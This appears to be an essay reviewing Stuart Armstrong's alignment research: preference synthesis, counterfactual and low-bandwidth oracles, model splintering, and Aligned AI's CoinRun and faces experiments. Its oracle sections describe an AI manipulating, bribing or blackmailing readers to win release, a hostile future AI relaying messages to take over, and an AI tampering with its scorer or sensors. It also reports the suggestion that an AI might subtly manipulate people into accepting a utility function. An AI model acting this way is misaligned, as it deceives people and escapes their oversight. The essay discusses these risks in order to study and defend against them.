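The appendix to the 2017 paper uses a poker example to suggest looking beyond behaviour. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have decided from his manner that he does have them. In this hand the two motives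 give exactly opposite reward functions, and both explain the call. Someone who could follow her reasoning might be able to tell them apart by seeing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob.

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong therefore looks for preferences inside people's mental models. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. Armstrong thought there was at least a 10% chance that the agenda could lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful elsewhere.

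The process begins with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I was rich" or "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged". Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Defining preferences this way is a normative assumption, and Armstrong acknowledged that "the universe does not compel us" to make it. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, he explained that this way of looking at people is meant to find out what they want so that an AI can satisfy it, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance" is meant to predict what they will do.

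People have only a few partial preferences in mind at once, so the agenda also includes those a person would form in response to short hypothetical questions. Long questions might create new preferences. The AI also has to work out what the person's concepts refer to, by checking which variables in her brain correspond to which things in the world. Armstrong would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because ordinary concepts may not apply there.

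The AI then groups similar preferences and extends each group to cover all possible situations, so a fear of mugging might become a general fear of violence and theft. Next, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Suppose the robot's owner wants to keep her letters, with a weight of 3, and to have a tidy hall, with a weight of 2. Leaving the box in the hall scores 3 and binning it scores 2, but moving it to a cupboard satisfies both preferences and scores 5. Armstrong expected most conflicts to have compromises like this.

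If there is no cupboard, her preferences about her preferences may decide the matter. She might wish she were less sentimental. The agenda uses such wishes to raise or lower the weights of other preferences. If this one halves the weight on keeping the letters to 1.5, binning them wins by 2 to 1.5. But a weak wish needn't overrule a strong attachment. People can also have preferences about the method, such as giving extra weight to simple principles. To avoid circularity, each preference about preferences can apply only to those on lower levels. Armstrong left preferences that refer to themselves as an unsolved problem.

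The synthesis produces a utility function for one person at roughly one time. Armstrong knew that human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but he thought a utility function would be more stable in an AI that could modify itself. The process should remove preferences that depend on factual mistakes, but it doesn't improve anyone's character, so a bigoted person would get a bigoted utility function.

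### Objections and replies

Charlie Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals for value learning but doubted that so much of it should be designed by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features for computers to look for before much larger models with fewer human-designed parts did better. Shah's review made a similar criticism. Armstrong defended spelling out the parts by arguing that any successful AI would have to solve these problems somehow, even if nobody could see how it did. An explicit definition would at least give researchers something to check the AI's results against. Shah disagreed that anyone had to solve these problems before building powerful AI.

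Steiner also suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in finding the partial preferences. An AI would need to recover both the preference and the mental model behind it, and training it to predict people wouldn't necessarily teach it to think in their terms. It might predict them better by modelling their biology, at a level of detail that doesn't include concepts like "healthy" or "rich". Armstrong conceded some of this in the agenda, where he wrote that combining partial preferences looked fairly manageable and that defining them was the tricky part.

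Another commenter doubted that even combining preferences was manageable. They valued conscious experience but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was conscious, and couldn't see how standard machine learning would extend that preference to every possible universe. The agenda had suggested that existing techniques should be enough. Armstrong replied that the difficulty was part of working out what concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all". This is a large concession, since the rest of the process depends on those concepts.

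Steiner also worried about relying on people's views of how to reason. People often recommend principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them, so each layer of such advice made him trust the result less. Armstrong had included some protection against this. His process doesn't let someone adopt whatever a long, persuasive argument recommends, and a strong preference against killing everyone should count against any combination of principles that leads there. That helps only if the AI has identified and weighted such preferences correctly.

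Another commenter asked how anyone would tell an AI to follow the idealised process, which no real computer could carry out in full, and why anyone should believe that it captured what people care about. Armstrong answered that designers would give the AI the definition, a way to connect it to the world and a list of valid approximations. For the second question he pointed to the arguments in the agenda, and he said that both points needed more research. He had also argued that a smart AI would recognise any outcome that people could clearly see was terrible. This is plausible as a claim about what the AI would know, but it assumes that designers have made the AI follow the definition.

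Designers have no independent answer against which to test the synthesised preferences. One reader observed that once designers have chosen a way to model people, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to find. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising or constructing a utility function rather than learning one. He thought it would be dangerous to assume that a true utility function existed when no theory offered an effective way to find it.

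Armstrong expected that if an AI told people what they really wanted, they would almost inevitably say no. He suggested involving them in constructing the answer. He also suggested that, if the utility function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more, and asked why they shouldn't just change the utility function when they disagreed with it.

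*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the starting point that Armstrong shares with much of the field. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. It also questions whether people or AIs should maximise expected utility at all. Armstrong's agenda, written five years earlier, partly answers these objections. It includes people's ideals and their views about their own wants, and Armstrong defends the utility function for its stability, without claiming that it describes how people think. But the agenda still puts all these values on one scale. If the owner thinks that no amount of tidiness could make up for losing her letters, and also that the two can't be compared, the process still has to give them weights.

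## Counterfactual oracles and model splintering

An AI that only answers questions, called an oracle, might seem to need much less knowledge of people's values than one that acts for them. An oracle could tell the robot's owner which of her letters were going mouldy, and she would decide whether to throw them out.

### Why an oracle might manipulate its readers

An oracle still affects the world through what people do with its answers. If its designers reward it for accuracy, it can score well by making a self-fulfilling prediction. In one of Armstrong's examples, an oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. A more capable oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control.

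In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the AI, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. A capable oracle would find that answer and give it. Designers could prevent this by always switching the oracle off before anyone read its answer. The oracle would then gain nothing by manipulating people, but it would also have no reason to give useful answers.

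### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer:

1. Someone asks a question and the oracle answers.
2. With a small probability, a random process hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits to see what happens, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
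4. Otherwise the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't, F is the outcome and o is the forecast. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets its best average score by reporting the average outcome it expects. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

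Suppose a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8 if nobody sees a forecast. A forecast of 6 scores −4 in either case. A forecast of 8 scores 0 or −16, an average of −8, so 6 is better. If there is a 1% chance that the answer stays hidden, the expected rewards are −0.04 and −0.08, and 6 is still the better forecast. A message that persuaded readers to release the AI would earn nothing if they read it and would score badly if they didn't.

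But people who read the forecast may react to it. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that a company's profit after a forecast was read would be 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the average profit would otherwise have been 6, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, but the average profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An ordinary oracle, scored on the actual profit, would forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate, but its design removes the incentive to influence events.

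The experiment used a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. The network learned only from its hidden answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the answers that people read. This is how a counterfactual oracle should behave, since it uses the technique behind utility indifference to answer as though nobody will ever read the answer.

The counterfactual design also restricts what people can ask. Asking "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if doctors try the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden, so that the automatic system has a result to score the answer against. If an answer is hidden, people also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

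Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as yes and no. People read every answer, so a forecast can still be self-fulfilling, but the oracle cannot compose a persuasive message.

### The contest for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong announced a contest on LessWrong, with $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask either kind of oracle. In his example, a funder has to choose among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that, if the oracle's answer stays hidden, they will pay for two teams chosen at random and compare them after a year. They then ask the counterfactual oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival.

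One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the most popular future posts on the Alignment Forum. If the prediction stayed hidden, researchers would write their posts as usual, and software would measure how closely the prediction matched them. If the prediction was revealed, researchers could read the posts early. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong judged that the best ideas for counterfactual oracles used them in this way, to find out what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. Wei Dai won $350 for such suggestions and shared the $350 low-bandwidth prize with another entrant for an idea about predicting crime.

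Armstrong also paid $150 to an entrant who had found a flaw. The entrant had proposed asking the oracle what message people would most want to send themselves from a week in the future. By repeating this process, people could relay messages from much further ahead. But if a hostile AI arose in a future where the oracle's answers stayed hidden, it could write those messages and use them to take over the present. The entrant first concluded that nobody should use such oracles, but decided after some discussion that people could break the chain by giving up oracles for a week whenever a one-week forecast stayed hidden. A hostile AI that arose within that week could still get a message through.

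### Would it work in practice?

Forum readers complained that the design left unclear how capable the AI was supposed to be. A very capable one might tamper with the automatic scorer when nobody was looking at its answers. It might also seek rewards on later questions, and so still try to escape. Armstrong replied that designers can define the oracle's reward function to cover one question at a time and train it the same way. This determines what they reward, but a trained AI may learn to pursue something else.

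Another problem is that someone who needs an answer will ask again if the first one is hidden. One reader suggested that the oracle should assume that all its future answers would stay hidden too. Armstrong thought this would make things worse. If each answer has a 1% chance of staying hidden, the chance of five in a row staying hidden is one in ten billion. Every answer would describe that unlikely world, in which the person asking would probably be frustrated and behaving oddly. Armstrong preferred to discourage people from asking again.

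Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, asked whether training would produce such an oracle. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's forecast changed the outcome. An oracle that forecasts what will happen once people have read its answer would therefore do just as well in training as one that forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. Hiding a few answers at random, and training only on those, would favour the second kind, but this is slow and expensive and discards useful information. Rubi and Johannes thought it plausible that an oracle would learn to optimise only for the current question, but knew of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

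They also showed that two counterfactual oracles can undo each other's safeguards. Each one forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other's. Suppose two firms ask their oracles about the company in the earlier example, and the market reacts to either forecast by the same formula. Each oracle then forecasts 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast. The two forecasts are consistent only if both are 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer the design was meant to avoid. To rule this out, each oracle would have to make forecasts for a world where nobody could build oracles at all. Rubi and Johannes didn't know how to train for that, and forecasts about such a different world would often be less useful.

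### When concepts come apart

A counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers a machine can score, such as how much profit a company will make. Most of what people care about is harder to measure, and the concepts they use to describe it can stop applying to the world.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the 20th century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition had worked because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Once surgeons could stop and restart a heart, people had to decide which of these things they had meant by death, and they mostly settled on the brain.

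Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. If it affects something an AI values or is rewarded for, it is also value splintering. For example, an AI might get its reward from sensors that measure carbon dioxide in the air. Low readings and clean air go together until the AI learns to tamper with the sensors, and then the reward no longer matches what its designers wanted. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, extends a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

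Machine-learning researchers already worry about systems that fail on data unlike their training data. A system trained only on sharp photographs of cats may fail on a blurred one, but any person could still give the right answer. In a splintered case, the old definition may not determine a right answer. For example, a surgical patient whose heart has stopped is dead by one part of the old concept of death and alive by another.

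The boundary isn't sharp. Franklin and colleagues describe splintering as a variation on the older problem, and Armstrong told Filan that the cases lie on a continuum, from recognising a car in a new colour to replacing one theory of physics with another. A forum commenter proposed a clearer distinction, that a system can meet unfamiliar data without itself changing, whereas its concepts splinter when it revises its model of the world. Armstrong asked why this mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The commenter answered that designers would have to prevent the two problems in different ways.

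### Lions, huskies and several goals at once

An entry in an AI safety FAQ, *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, explains the company's method with a set of training pictures in which all the lions are in the desert and all the huskies are in the snow. A system that learns to tell them apart may be recognising either the animals or the backgrounds, and nothing in the pictures indicates which its designers wanted. The two interpretations give different answers for a lion in the snow.

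A standard system would already have settled on one of these interpretations, probably the simpler. Aligned AI wants a system to keep every interpretation that fits the training data and then choose safely among them. The system could show a person the lion in the snow and ask for a label, which would reveal what the task was. Armstrong thought that getting the right interpretation onto the list was harder than choosing it from the list.

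The system could also act cautiously on several interpretations at once. Suppose that an AI trained on videos of happy people can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of them. It has 100 units of resources and maximises the sum of the logarithms of the amounts it spends on each. An even split scores about 7.8, while spending 99 on videos and 1 on people scores about 4.6. The AI therefore chooses the even split, which produces many unnecessary videos but also makes many people happy.

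Keeping every interpretation could become unmanageable, because even a simple picture has hundreds of features. Armstrong gave Filan the example of images with one digit above another, where both digits are always 0 or both are always 1. A system could sort these by the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve in either. New, unlabelled images help narrow down which features the system needs to distinguish. If they include a 0 above a 1, it needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one, but it can still treat each digit as a whole.

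### Aligned AI's experiments

Aligned AI tested the first half of the method on photographs of faces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a labelled set in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A second, unlabelled set also includes some faces whose text doesn't match their expression. An algorithm has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one that sorts by expression and one by text.

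The task gets harder as mismatched pictures become rarer. Aligned AI compared its own methods with DivDis, an existing algorithm that trains one network to give several different answers and tends to work best when about half the pictures are mismatched. The best result was 92.5% accuracy with 10% mismatched. The best average score across rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903 out of 1. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75 on this test, so these results are well above chance but less impressive than they first look.

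The company then moved on to CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that if the coin is always at the far right during training, agents learn to run to the right. When the coin is somewhere else, they often go straight past it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent in the game *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent, ACE, had similar training, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward. From these it inferred two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. ACE then practised in the new levels, using its own estimate of when it had earned a reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and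 pursued the average of the two goals. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The paper presents this as a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat random movement by 16.20 percentage points, compared with only 3.63 for the ordinary agent. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Its behavior after running past the coin is better evidence, because it turned back while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

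It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from extrapolation, because ACE practised in levels with the coin in random places and the ordinary agent didn't. A fairer comparison would have included an agent that practised in those levels with the wrong goal. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper gives too little detail for other researchers to rebuild it.

Designers who foresee the problem can solve it more easily by varying the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. ACE would be more useful when nobody has foreseen the problem. Armstrong hoped to extend the approach to language models, but neither of these experiments tested it on one.

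### Is any of this new, and is there one right answer?

Koen Holtman, the systems architect, thought that the faces benchmark overlapped with older problems such as clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups. He said one could sort the faces into four groups, use the labelled pictures to identify two of them, and build both classifiers from there, though he didn't expect this method to win the benchmark. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy version of a tool for monitoring AI systems already in use, which would alert engineers when features that had occurred together no longer did. Holtman agreed that this was a good way to frame it.

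Filan was more worried about how many extrapolations there could be. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Someone who has always wanted more money in the bank might want it forever, or might want it only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and then want less. Both goals fit everything they have done so far. Past that length, the two goals are exact opposites, so averaging them would leave the AI with no preference.

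Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly and that his cautious averaging fails when goals are directly opposed. But he thought an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless there was evidence for it. He argued that a goal is no more likely to vanish for no reason than to double, and that those two possibilities average out to the original. He added that nothing else in human values behaves like Filan's example, and that people would say they didn't want their values to reverse when the blockchain grew.

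Filan pressed him on how an AI would know which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Armstrong compared this to the general problem of predicting the future from the past, which people manage in practice. He also admitted that, as his own theorem implied, an AI using what people say about their values must make assumptions about how their words relate to those values.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that the work addressed the most dangerous case. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he expected that an AI's abilities would at some point spread rapidly to new areas but its good behaviour would not. He thought asking people about ambiguous pictures was worth doing, but that it wouldn't help anyone make such an AI pursue a chosen goal in the first place. His colleague Rob Bensinger likened the difference between making image classifiers cautious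 and making a very capable AI safe to the difference between building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

Armstrong replied that he wanted an AI's goals to update whenever its model of the world did, so that it would become better aligned as it became more capable. He had turned to simple pictures because, after years of work, he believed philosophy and mathematics had taken the problem as far as they could for the time being. Soares said he still couldn't find a plan in this for very capable systems. Armstrong had explained why he was running experiments, but had not shown that their results would apply to such systems.

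### Can an AI be safe without knowing human values?

Many safety proposals try to avoid specifying human values by asking for something simpler, such as an AI that has little effect on the world. Armstrong argued that these proposals also need value extrapolation. Examples of low-impact behaviour are easy to give, but a definition that fits all of them can still fail in a new situation.

Another alignment researcher disagreed. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to help as much as possible, to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. Following these instructions seems much easier than working out her preferences for every possible situation and then maximising them. An AI could learn what most people find acceptable by watching many videos, without learning all of Alice's peculiarities.

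Armstrong agreed that an AI could make tea without destroying the world. But he thought, as he did about corrigibility, that an AI that understood human preferences well enough to judge the side effects "may as well be fully aligned anyway". He asked what the cautious assistant should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people adopted, and either would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. The other researcher answered that it should stop and ask, and that people shouldn't put it in charge of anything where doing nothing is dangerous, such as a power grid. This limits what such an AI can do, but shows how it could be useful without a complete account of anyone's values.

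Some of Armstrong's own remarks support a middle position. When he introduced model splintering in 2020, he wrote that oracles and low-impact AIs might need to resolve only some ambiguities. He later discussed wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of the measurement behind its reward, and told Filan he saw a 40% chance of finding a formula for it that would hardly need to refer to values.
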